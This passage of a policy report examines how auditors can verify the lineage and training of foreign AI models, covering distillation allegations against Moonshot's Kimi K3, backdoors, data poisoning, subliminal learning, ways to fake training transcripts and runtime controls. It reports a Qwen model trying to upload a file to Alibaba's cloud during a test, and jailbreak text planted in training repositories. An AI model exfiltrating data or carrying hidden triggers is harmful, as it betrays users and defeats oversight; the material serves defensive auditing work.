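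Most lineage cases offer no such clue. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries. Any participant could add a harmful behaviour, which makes it hard to say who is accountable. A ban on products built with DeepSeek is enforceable only if someone can recognise DeepSeek's model under another name.

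When both sets of weights are available, the tests are very good. Developers start training from random weights, and a fine-tuned copy keeps traces of its parent's starting point. An auditor can look for these traces because the units inside a network have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. The auditor makes m shuffled copies of model A and measures how well each lines up with model B. If A and B began independently, the real A should match B no better than the shuffled copies do. The p-value is

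p = (1 + k) / (1 + m),

where k is the number of shuffled copies that match B at least as well as the real A does. Unlike membership inference, this test has a known false-positive rate, because the auditor can create the comparison cases.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 open models and identified every related pair, even after extensive fine-tuning. They also built a test for weights that someone has rearranged or partly retrained as a disguise. This test doesn't give an exact p-value, but it could show which parts of a larger Llama model Meta had cut down to make a smaller one. Another method, *REEF* (2024), compares the models' internal activations on the same texts. It still works after someone has merged several models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights. The parents of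 a merged model usually share an ancestor, so a positive result may not identify the immediate parents.

If the auditor can only query the models, errors become more common. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same prompts, count how often they choose the same next token, and check whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters, the test identified 80–90% of the derived models, and 5–10% of its positive results were wrong.

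A developer has a stronger test for a suspected copy of its own model. Models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the probabilities a suspect model assigns to the original training data correlate with the order of that data. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. A foreign auditor usually can't run this test because it requires knowing the training order.

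None of these error rates applies to distillation. A distilled model usually starts from different weights than its teacher, so a weight comparison will correctly show that the two are independent. The auditor has to look for the teacher's style in the student's writing. Chat models' styles are recognisable enough that in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written a text with 97% accuracy. But a model that was never distilled from Claude may still sound like it because its developer scraped web pages that Claude helped write.

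A teacher's developer can prepare better evidence in advance by watermarking the teacher's answers, which means slightly favouring certain words according to a secret rule. Sander and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student picks up a statistical trace of the watermark, which they could detect with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked.

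### Did Moonshot distil Kimi K3 from Fable 5?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Within a week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, on a large scale, and called it theft (Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several researchers replied that nobody had offered evidence and that copyright does not protect a model's output (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models and credits its own innovations (Just Security, *Regulate,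 Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*).

Moonshot's defenders rely mainly on timing. Moonshot employee Randy Xian wrote that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. In *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, ignacyr reports that the company counted 37 days. Nathan Lambert, who tracks open models and used to build them at Ai2, concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher", according to Just Security.

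Either interval is almost certainly too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but it doesn't rule out fine-tuning, where distillation mostly takes place. In the podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Florian Brand describe how Chinese laboratories extract a stronger model's reasoning and use it as training examples before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning involves millions of attempts at tasks, and Lambert argues that having Fable grade them would be far too slow and expensive. Moonshot would therefore have had to collect Fable's answers, fine-tune on them and finish its reinforcement learning within two to five weeks. That is possible if Fable's answers were a late addition to the training data, but the short time makes it unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's ability.

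The model's behaviour offers only weak clues. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* says distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, is clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it. It mentions a hypothesis that K3 is oddly weak at cyberattacks because Fable refuses such tasks and so could not teach them. The joint British and American tests did place K3 well below the US frontier on cyber tasks, but less training on those tasks would produce the same result. The same post notes that a preliminary estimate puts K3's overall capability exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models, so there is no sudden jump that distillation from a new teacher would explain. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert concludes that distillation from closed American models contributed at most a relatively small amount.

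Nobody has measured how much it contributes. Brand points out that a laboratory would have to reveal its jailbreaking methods to publish the comparison. Lambert adds that researchers who train on reasoning examples have repeatedly failed to show that examples from the strongest model produce the best results. Anthropic, which sells the model in question, reports significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected.

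### What the accusers' logs show

The case that Moonshot used Claude in some form is much stronger than the case about Fable. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes another 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot.

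Moonshot allegedly forwarded requests from its customers to Claude, presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's, and kept some of the exchanges for training. It reportedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. Claude normally returns a coded reference to its private reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Moonshot allegedly saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into readable text in new sessions.

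If this account is right, it also undermines black-box lineage tests. Someone who asked Moonshot's service which model it was and was told "Claude" may have been talking to Claude, so similar answers from the two services would prove nothing about K3's training. Testing the downloaded weights, which Moonshot released on 27 July, avoids this problem. Even then, a model that calls itself Claude may have learned the name from web text or purchased examples.

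In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the charge about Fable official in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies state that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They list 18 models from which Moonshot allegedly distilled, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may download. They also list the skills Moonshot wanted, such as software engineering and mathematics, and the ways Chinese companies disguised their traffic.

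These conclusions rest on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect, and they do not fully match Anthropic's own report from the same month. Anthropic writes that only one distillation case involved a model of Fable's class or above. Its account of Moonshot names only Opus, a less powerful model, while its account of Zhipu describes an attempt to distill Fable that Zhipu abandoned. Both documents can still be true. Anthropic says that the "vast majority" of the relayed requests went to Opus, so some may have gone to other models, and the agencies may have their own sources.

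The dates in the section on DeepSeek are a clearer problem. The agencies state that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used both for later versions of V3, so this may be careless summarising rather than a false accusation, but it is still a reason to want the underlying records.

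The agencies add that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns, and that the agencies qualify even this with "likely". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

| Evidence | Who can examine it | What it can establish |
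|---|---|---|
| Account, payment and traffic records | Anthropic, and agencies it shares them with | Who probably sent the requests, and how many |
| Release dates | Anyone | Which teachers came too late for which students |
| Style, or a model calling itself Claude | Anyone with K3's weights | Some contact with Claude's text, by an unknown route |
| A watermark in the teacher's answers | Anyone with the weights and the secret rule | Training on those answers, with a known error rate |
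| Moonshot's training data | Moonshot | Which answers it used, and at which stage |

Traffic records alone cannot show that K3 was trained on Claude's answers, because Moonshot might have collected them and then discarded them. Anthropic could test whether K3 was trained on them with a version of the canary test. Claude's wording is partly random, so each answer Moonshot received was one of many that Claude might have given. For each logged request, Anthropic would use the same version of Claude, with the same settings, to generate a new answer and keep it private. An independent laboratory would then use K3's weights to compute which of the two answers is more probable. If Moonshot had never trained on the logged answers, the logged answer would be the more probable one about half the time.

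The effect on any single answer would be tiny, but there are millions of them. With n independent pairs, a logged answer that wins a share s of the time gives

z = (s − 0.5) / (0.5/√n).

If s were only 52%, about 15,600 pairs would give z = 5, a result that chance would produce less than once in a million tests. Running the test separately on Fable's and Opus's answers would address the real dispute. A positive result would not prove that Moonshot collected the answers itself, since Anthropic reports that resellers also record exchanges with Claude and sell them to laboratories. Finding no effect would be inconclusive, because later reinforcement learning might have erased the trace.

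Following the agencies' advice to American companies could also produce evidence of this kind. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less useful. If the alterations followed a secret statistical rule, they would also serve as a watermark. The Next Web objects that some suspects will be ordinary customers, who would get worse answers without knowing it.

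### Traits that pass through clean data

Even if Moonshot handed over every Claude transcript it had used, reading them might not reveal what K3 had learned. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the lists. That copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies also passed between models this way, through data in which a reader would find nothing wrong.

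The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. When they do, the teacher's new trait corresponds to a particular direction of change in those weights, and imitating any of the teacher's output tends to push the student in that direction too. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, turned this into a test that an auditor can run before training the student:

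coverage = cos(d₀, u),

where d₀ is the direction of the student's first update and u is the direction in which the teacher moved when it acquired the trait. In small networks that classify digits, coverage predicted almost perfectly which students would pick up more of the trait.

It did not work for language models, because the student could pick up traits in other ways. Madl removed a company's name from everything the student learned to predict, but the student still gave the name an average probability of 40% in new contexts, about 2,500 times the original figure. The teacher's preference had also raised the probabilities of related words, and the student picked it up from those. The two models did not need to share a starting point for this to happen. An auditor who has the finished model and its base version can look for single words whose probability has risen suspiciously. The danger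 is probably smaller when answers are bought through a closed service, which usually returns the chosen words without the probabilities of all the alternatives.

A conditional behaviour was harder to catch. Madl trained a teacher model to agree with users' false statements, then hid the words that signal agreement or correction from the student model during training. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four audits failed to detect it in two families of models.

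Searching distilled data for forbidden names or opinions can therefore find crude contamination, but it cannot show that the student is free of unwanted traits. If teacher and student share an ancestor, an auditor has more reason to worry about traits that leave no sign in the data. Claude and Kimi presumably started from unrelated weights, so the owl effect is unlikely between them. It is a more realistic risk for a company that fine-tunes Qwen on answers from someone else's altered copy of the same Qwen model. For conditional behaviours, Madl sees more promise in controlling and documenting the training pipeline than in any check on the finished model, but a foreign auditor can verify such records only with the developer's help.

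## Checking the training itself with the developer's cooperation

A developer who wants to convince a distrustful foreign auditor can hand over a training transcript, a record of the data, code, random seeds and intermediate weights that lets someone else re-run the training. The auditor could repeat all of the training and check that it produces the same model, but this would take as much computing power as the original training. A government that did it for every model would need as much as all the developers combined.

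In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a method called proof of training data, which requires less computation. The auditor runs lightweight tests on the whole training transcript and repeats only small parts of the training.

### Re-running parts of the training

The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. The checkpoints divide the training into segments that the auditor can examine separately.

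1. **Fix the order of the data.** Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the document changes. The hashes together determine a random seed, which sets both the initial weights and the order in which the model reads the documents.
2. **Commit to the record.** The developer gives the auditor the transcript, or at first only hashes of the data and checkpoints. After that, the developer can't swap anything without the auditor noticing.
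3. **Test samples from every segment.** The auditor draws about 1% of the documents and checks whether each checkpoint shows signs of having just learned from them. The auditor also checks that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
4. **Re-run some segments.** The auditor takes every segment that failed a test, adds others at random, and repeats the training from the developer's checkpoint at the start of each one.
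5. **Compare.** The resulting weights should be close to the developer's next checkpoint.

The seed in step 1 is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ means joining the items end to end, and r is a number the developer picks in order to run several experiments on the same data. The seed makes it hard to remove something from the record afterwards. If a developer trained on propaganda and later deleted it from the list, the shorter list would give a different seed. The real checkpoints would then match neither the starting weights nor the order of the data.

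Step 3 works because a model predicts text it has just read slightly better than other text. The auditor measures this as

M(d, W) = (average loss on texts held back from training) − (loss on document d),

using the weights W at a given checkpoint. M should be highest at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained d. These tests cost about 1.3% as much as the original training, not counting the re-runs in step 4.

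Researchers had already proposed a similar scheme, proof of learning, to let developers show that they own a model. Others soon found ways to fake the transcripts. The table lists these methods and two that Choi and colleagues added.

| Way of faking the transcript | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Start from weights already close to the final ones | The seed dictates the starting weights |
| Design or reorder data to steer training towards chosen weights | The seed dictates an order that the developer cannot choose |
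| Join the start of one training run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and memory of earlier data stops there |
| Smooth out the jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints have not memorised the declared data |
| Train on extra data without declaring it | Re-running the segment gives different weights |
| Declare data that the model never read | The checkpoint has memorised too little of it |

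Choi and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or that their defences are provably secure. They tested the defences on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters whose training they divided into 18 segments, and on public models with up to a billion parameters. The memorisation signal got clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training. The method also requires preparation before training, because nobody can add the right seed to a Qwen or DeepSeek model whose developer trained it without one.

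### Why two honest runs differ

Even an honest re-run does not give identical weights. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. In training, many processors work in parallel and may add their results in a different order each time. Later steps can amplify the differences.

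The auditor therefore has to accept weights that are merely close. Choi and colleagues use a relative error from earlier work on proof of learning,

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖),

where W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the auditor's result. Dividing by the average distance that the weights moved makes long and short segments comparable. Because each re-run starts from the developer's own checkpoint, rounding differences build up only within one segment.

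If the auditor sets the tolerance too low, honest developers will fail. If it is too high, a dishonest developer can change the weights undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small changes, which might be enough to insert a backdoor.

The problem is worse across borders, because the auditor needs hardware that can reproduce the original run. An American agency with Nvidia chips might have to check a model that a Chinese company trained on Huawei chips, which may round differently. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run a segment chosen by the auditor and save checkpoints more often, so that the auditor would have to reproduce only a small piece. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites research that makes runs reproducible by removing the hardware's randomness. If this worked for a full training run, the auditor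 could demand an exact match.

### How many segments to re-run

If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor re-runs k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the training segments are false, re-running 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. The chance falls to 3% if only one segment in 10,000 is false.

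The 300 re-runs would be affordable. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. If it had divided the training into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 would take about 84,000 chip-hours, or roughly $170,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. The developer would also have to store about 13 petabytes of checkpoints. But if only one segment were false, the auditor would have to re-run 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

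One segment could be enough for a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents sufficed. If each had 1,000 tokens, together they would make up less than 0.02% of a segment of V3's training, which would hold about 1.5 billion tokens. The smallest undeclared addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of a segment. Even an auditor who re-ran the right segment might therefore see a difference no larger than normal rounding. Spreading the documents over 250 segments wouldn't make them easier to detect. A sample of 300 segments would include seven or eight of the poisoned ones, but each would differ from the record by less than one part in a million.

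Fine-tuning is easier to check because it is usually much shorter. DeepSeek reported only about 5,000 chip-hours for V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an auditor could re-run all of the fine-tuning and avoid the sampling problem. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that a secret loyalty is most likely to enter during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its training data as it goes, so the developer cannot hash the data in advance. Choi and colleagues say their method does not cover reinforcement learning, which is a large gap because developers now rely heavily on it.

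### Proofs that keep the data secret

Choi and colleagues assume the auditor is allowed to see the data, code and weights. Few companies would give all this to a foreign government, and Chinese law can forbid it. One option is to bring the material together only on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it.

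The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without disclosing them. The developer then translates the training into a very long list of equations and proves that numbers matching the commitment satisfy all of them.

A simpler check shows why verifying a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, gives C. Repeating the multiplication takes about n³ steps. An auditor can instead choose a list of random numbers r and test whether

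A(Br) = Cr,

which takes only about 3n² steps. If C is wrong, the test will almost certainly fail. For n = 10,000, the auditor does 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. Zero-knowledge systems use related random checks but also hide A, B and C.

The auditor can usually check a finished proof in seconds. The developer's costs are much higher:

| What the proof certifies | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
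|---|---|---|
| One training step for a whole network | 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step for a small add-on | 13 billion | 2–4 minutes for models of 3–13 billion |
| Processing 2,048 tokens of text | 13 billion | About 13 minutes |
| Writing an answer | 31 billion | About 0.02 seconds per token |
| A test score for weights fixed in advance | 13 billion | About 2 minutes |

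The first and last rows come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the others from Xia and colleagues. The systems differ in security and hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. A company, Attestable, published the 31-billion-parameter result on its blog.

Only the first two rows concern training. The first is for an image classifier, and proving time depends on the network's design as well as its size. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that another system proves each update in under a second for a simpler network with about as many parameters. These networks are tens of thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

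The fine-tuning result comes from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose system freezes the original model and trains only a small set of extra weights. Proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and a run of 1,000 steps on the largest model would take about three days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a similar system, but Xia and colleagues found no model size for it. A company that adapts Qwen could use such a proof to show customers what it added, but the proof wouldn't show how Alibaba trained Qwen.

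Liang and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to prove the full training of a language model. If the overhead were also a thousandfold, proving V3's training would take 2.8 billion chip-hours, or about $5.6 billion at DeepSeek's assumed price. Their system therefore proves only how well a model scores on test questions, which the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. An auditor in Beijing could use this to check an American company's claim about a closed model without seeing the weights. The proof would be evidence about the model's behaviour on those questions, but not about its training. Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof, and the two-minute figure is the sum of separate measurements of the model's components.

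Another drawback of a zero-knowledge proof is that it hides the documents an auditor worried about the data would want to read. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial solution called ZkAudit. After committing to the dataset and proving that it produced the weights, the developer can answer specific questions about the data, such as how many documents came from a list of state-run news sites, and prove that the answers are correct. The auditor still has to know what to ask, as with hidden triggers.

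### Attestation by secure hardware

With attestation, the auditor relies on a chip instead of a mathematical proof. A secure processor computes hashes of the program, the data and the starting weights, runs the training, and signs a statement that links them to the resulting weights. A chain of such statements could cover a whole training run if each segment starts from exactly the weights the previous one produced. The auditor needs to see only the hashes and signatures.

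Attestation is much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but Xia and colleagues point out that the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of its secure area. The chip signs statements with an internal secret key that the manufacturer vouches for, and anyone who obtains such a key can sign false statements. In 2018, researchers extracted a signing key from Intel's secure hardware in an attack called Foreshadow. A developer that wants to deceive an auditor has physical access to the chips and may have a government's help.

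Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make most of the secure processors in data centres, are all American. A Chinese auditor may suspect that US agencies could obtain the chips' keys or have a weakness built in. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. An American auditor would have the same doubts about a statement signed by a Huawei chip, since Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. Hardware that both sides have inspected would help, but rival states would probably need a treaty to arrange it.

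### What a perfect transcript leaves open

If all of this worked, an auditor would know for certain which data had produced a model, which would settle some disputes about training history. For example, Anthropic could compare its logs with Moonshot's verified training data to see whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers.

A transcript doesn't show that the data are harmless. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text later let users get around the model's safeguards. An accurate transcript would have listed those repositories, and every re-run would have matched.

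The auditor could screen the data for anything harmful, but recent research suggests that this is unreliable. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that data approved by a safety screen could still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that, in small models, mixing harmless data with weak poison can sometimes produce a backdoor. A screen that judges each document separately could miss such a combination. It could also miss subliminal learning, in which traits pass between related models through innocuous data.

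Large training sets make screening even harder. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough for a backdoor, an attacker would have to supply 1,000 times as much text, or about 287 million tokens, to get that many through. That is only 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The example assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model with five trillion parameters, nearly 400 times the size of the largest model in the experiments. If such a model needed more, the attacker's task would be harder.

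A verified transcript would still be valuable, because access to the training data helped more than any prompt in Lamerton and Roger's audits. With the transcript, the auditor would at least know that the developer had trained on the data it shared.

### Records to keep during development

Choi and colleagues' method needs good records, and Banerjee and Aarne set out how developers could keep them. Their report, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in June 2026, is about protecting American models from sabotage. Its main proposals for the development stage would suit any country's developers:

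- **Replayable training.** Developers should find ways to make training runs repeatable, so that independent auditors can check them.
- **Signed checkpoints.** A digital signature on each saved version would expose anyone who replaced it with a poisoned one.
- **Records of where data came from.** These would include the web address and date of each page, the name of the model that wrote any synthetic text, and every filter applied.
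- **Protected storage.** Developers would keep datasets on systems that do not allow overwriting, and several people would have to approve any change to the data or the release of a model.
- **Planted test samples.** Developers would add known bad documents to check that the filters still catch them.

Some of these measures are expensive. Banerjee and Aarne would like snapshots of the weights, data and settings at every training step, but expect storing them all to be impractical. They also accept that many of the measures would slow developers down, and doubt that market pressure alone will lead to enough investment.

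For a foreign auditor, the main weakness is that the developer keeps the records. Signatures and approvals guard against hackers and rogue employees, but not against the company itself. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls. The records would be more convincing if the developer sent hashes of them to an outside body every day during training. The developer could still enter false records at the time, but it could not rewrite them months later, once it knew what the auditor was looking for.

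### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain has tried a similar arrangement with telecommunications equipment. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products they examined. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

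The inspectors had Huawei's source code, which is more than any foreign auditor of a Chinese AI model is publicly known to have had. Even so, in July 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Huawei's equipment posed no risk to national security, according to The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018). One reason, Commsrisk explained, was that the software running in British networks might not be the software the centre had inspected. To rule this out, the inspectors needed to build the product from the source code and show that the result matched the installed version.

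Progress was slow. By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight product builds, but each match was a special project, not a normal result of Huawei's build process, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each version. In 2020 Huawei supplied another eight builds that met the standard and promised to do the same for all its network products sold in Britain from that December. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

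The poor quality was the other reason for the limited assurance. The centre found serious flaws, some of which forced British operators to take emergency measures in 2019. Huawei fixed many of the flaws, and the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Like the tests of DeepSeek's safeguards, the inspections produced good evidence of careless engineering but none of sabotage.

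Matching an inspected product to a deployed one is easier for an open-weight model, because a customer can compare the hash of the downloaded file with that of the file the auditor tested. A closed service has the same problem the British faced, since the developer could show the auditor one model and serve another. Attestation or a proof for each answer could in principle rule that out. For AI, the harder task is connecting the file to the training that produced it. Engineers can rebuild ordinary software from source code in hours and, with care, get an identical copy, but training a model takes weeks and the result varies. Reading the training data also does not reveal what a model will do in the way that reading source code can for a program.

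Huawei also had a strong reason to cooperate, because it wanted to keep selling to British operators. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from users such as Airbnb, so it has less to gain from opening its records to them.

Despite Huawei's cooperation, the British government decided in July 2020 to remove the company's equipment from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The decision followed new American sanctions that restricted Huawei's supply of chips. The NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance once Huawei redesigned its products.

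## Deciding whether to use a model that cannot be fully checked

Most buyers of a foreign AI model have to decide with far less evidence than Britain had about Huawei. But some risks depend on where the model runs, and a buyer who downloads the weights can control that.

### What running the model yourself removes

A company that uses a developer's own service sends every prompt to the developer's computers, but if it runs the downloaded weights instead, the prompts stay on machines it has chosen. According to IANS, the House committees that criticised Airbnb and DoorDash acknowledged that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China. The University of Notre Dame's *DeepSeek Explained* compares the model to an engine and the chatbot to the car around it. The university does not approve services that DeepSeek controls, but it explains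 to its users how to try the same models more safely.

A company that runs the weights itself also rules out silent updates, because the file stays the same until the company replaces it. The model keeps working even if a government cuts off the developer's service, as happened to overseas users of Fable 5.

This protection is expensive for the largest models. At eight bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Kimi K3 would need about four times as much memory. Many companies therefore rent the hardware. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on a US service provider's infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb has to trust that provider with its data, though the provider is at least subject to US law.

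A company can still come to depend on the developer for newer versions. In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models in October 2026. Export limits cannot disable a file already downloaded, but they could prevent its users from getting newer versions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Keeping a substitute ready would shorten the six months, but the company would have to test and maintain two models.

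### Controls for the risks that remain

If a model writes weak code, gives slanted answers or has hidden triggers, these problems are in its weights and remain wherever it runs. A company can limit the damage without knowing whether any of them is deliberate.

| Risk | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends out data or runs harmful commands | A sandbox, a closed-off environment with access only to approved addresses | The agent can't freely install software or look things up |
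| Weak code | Scanners, attacks on the running program, human review of logins and access rights | Staff time, and some flaws still get through |
| Worse work for certain customers | Removing names and affiliations from prompts | Lost context, and other files may reveal the customer |
| Slanted answers | Sending sensitive subjects to another model or a fixed reply | A second system, and some questions go to the wrong one |
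| A trigger in incoming text | Paraphrasing the text before the model reads it | Delay and lost detail, and no protection if the trigger is a situation |
| A harmful answer of any kind | A second model as reviewer | More computing and many false alarms |
| A harmful action of any kind | A limited role, such as drafting replies that an employee sends | Less of the saving that made automation attractive |

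A sandbox probably gives the most protection for the effort when the model is used as an agent, because it works even if nobody has found the trigger. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to Alibaba's cloud, it failed only because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection. A sandbox does not protect against harm in the work itself, such as a security hole in a program that the model writes and the company installs elsewhere.

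Companies need to review AI-written code whoever made the model. In Lagonsin's test, most of the American models' programs were broken or insecure. The only extra work in using a Chinese model is therefore any review that an American model wouldn't need. Removing the customer's identity from the prompt takes even less work, and it addresses the alleged problem in the coding studies, where the prompt named the customer. It won't work if the code itself mentions a defence contract.

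Using a second model to review the first one's answers is harder to do well at large volumes. A model that passes 10,000 tests without a fault could still have a fault rate of about 0.03%, which would produce about 24 bad answers a day at Airbnb's volume of 80,000 daily exchanges. If the reviewer model caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other answers, it would flag about 19 bad answers and 800 harmless ones. Employees would spend about 27 hours a day checking the alerts at two minutes each, and about five bad answers would still reach customers. The company could instead block every flagged answer automatically, but about 800 customers a day would then get a delayed or generic reply unnecessarily.

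The reviewing model should preferably come from a different lineage, since two models trained on the same teacher model's answers may share its habits. This may matter less for political falsehoods. In Casademunt and colleagues' study, a Qwen model detected them in its own answers almost as well as an American model did. Nobody has shown the same for deliberately weakened code.

A model can work in a limited role even when nobody can check every answer. Airbnb uses another Qwen model to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, so checking even a random 1% would mean reading 2,500 summaries daily. A model that only summarises may mislead its readers, but it cannot issue a refund or delete an account.

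### The US order against DeepSeek

The US government has excluded DeepSeek from its own systems in two steps. In the first, in December 2025, Congress banned it from the intelligence agencies' systems, with exceptions for national security purposes and research (summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*).

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the exclusion to federal civilian agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026, but did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It requires agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove those they already have. The order does not cover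 national security systems.

Under the 2018 Act, a Federal Acquisition Security Council recommends which suppliers or products to exclude. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence can then order exclusions, each for a different part of the government.

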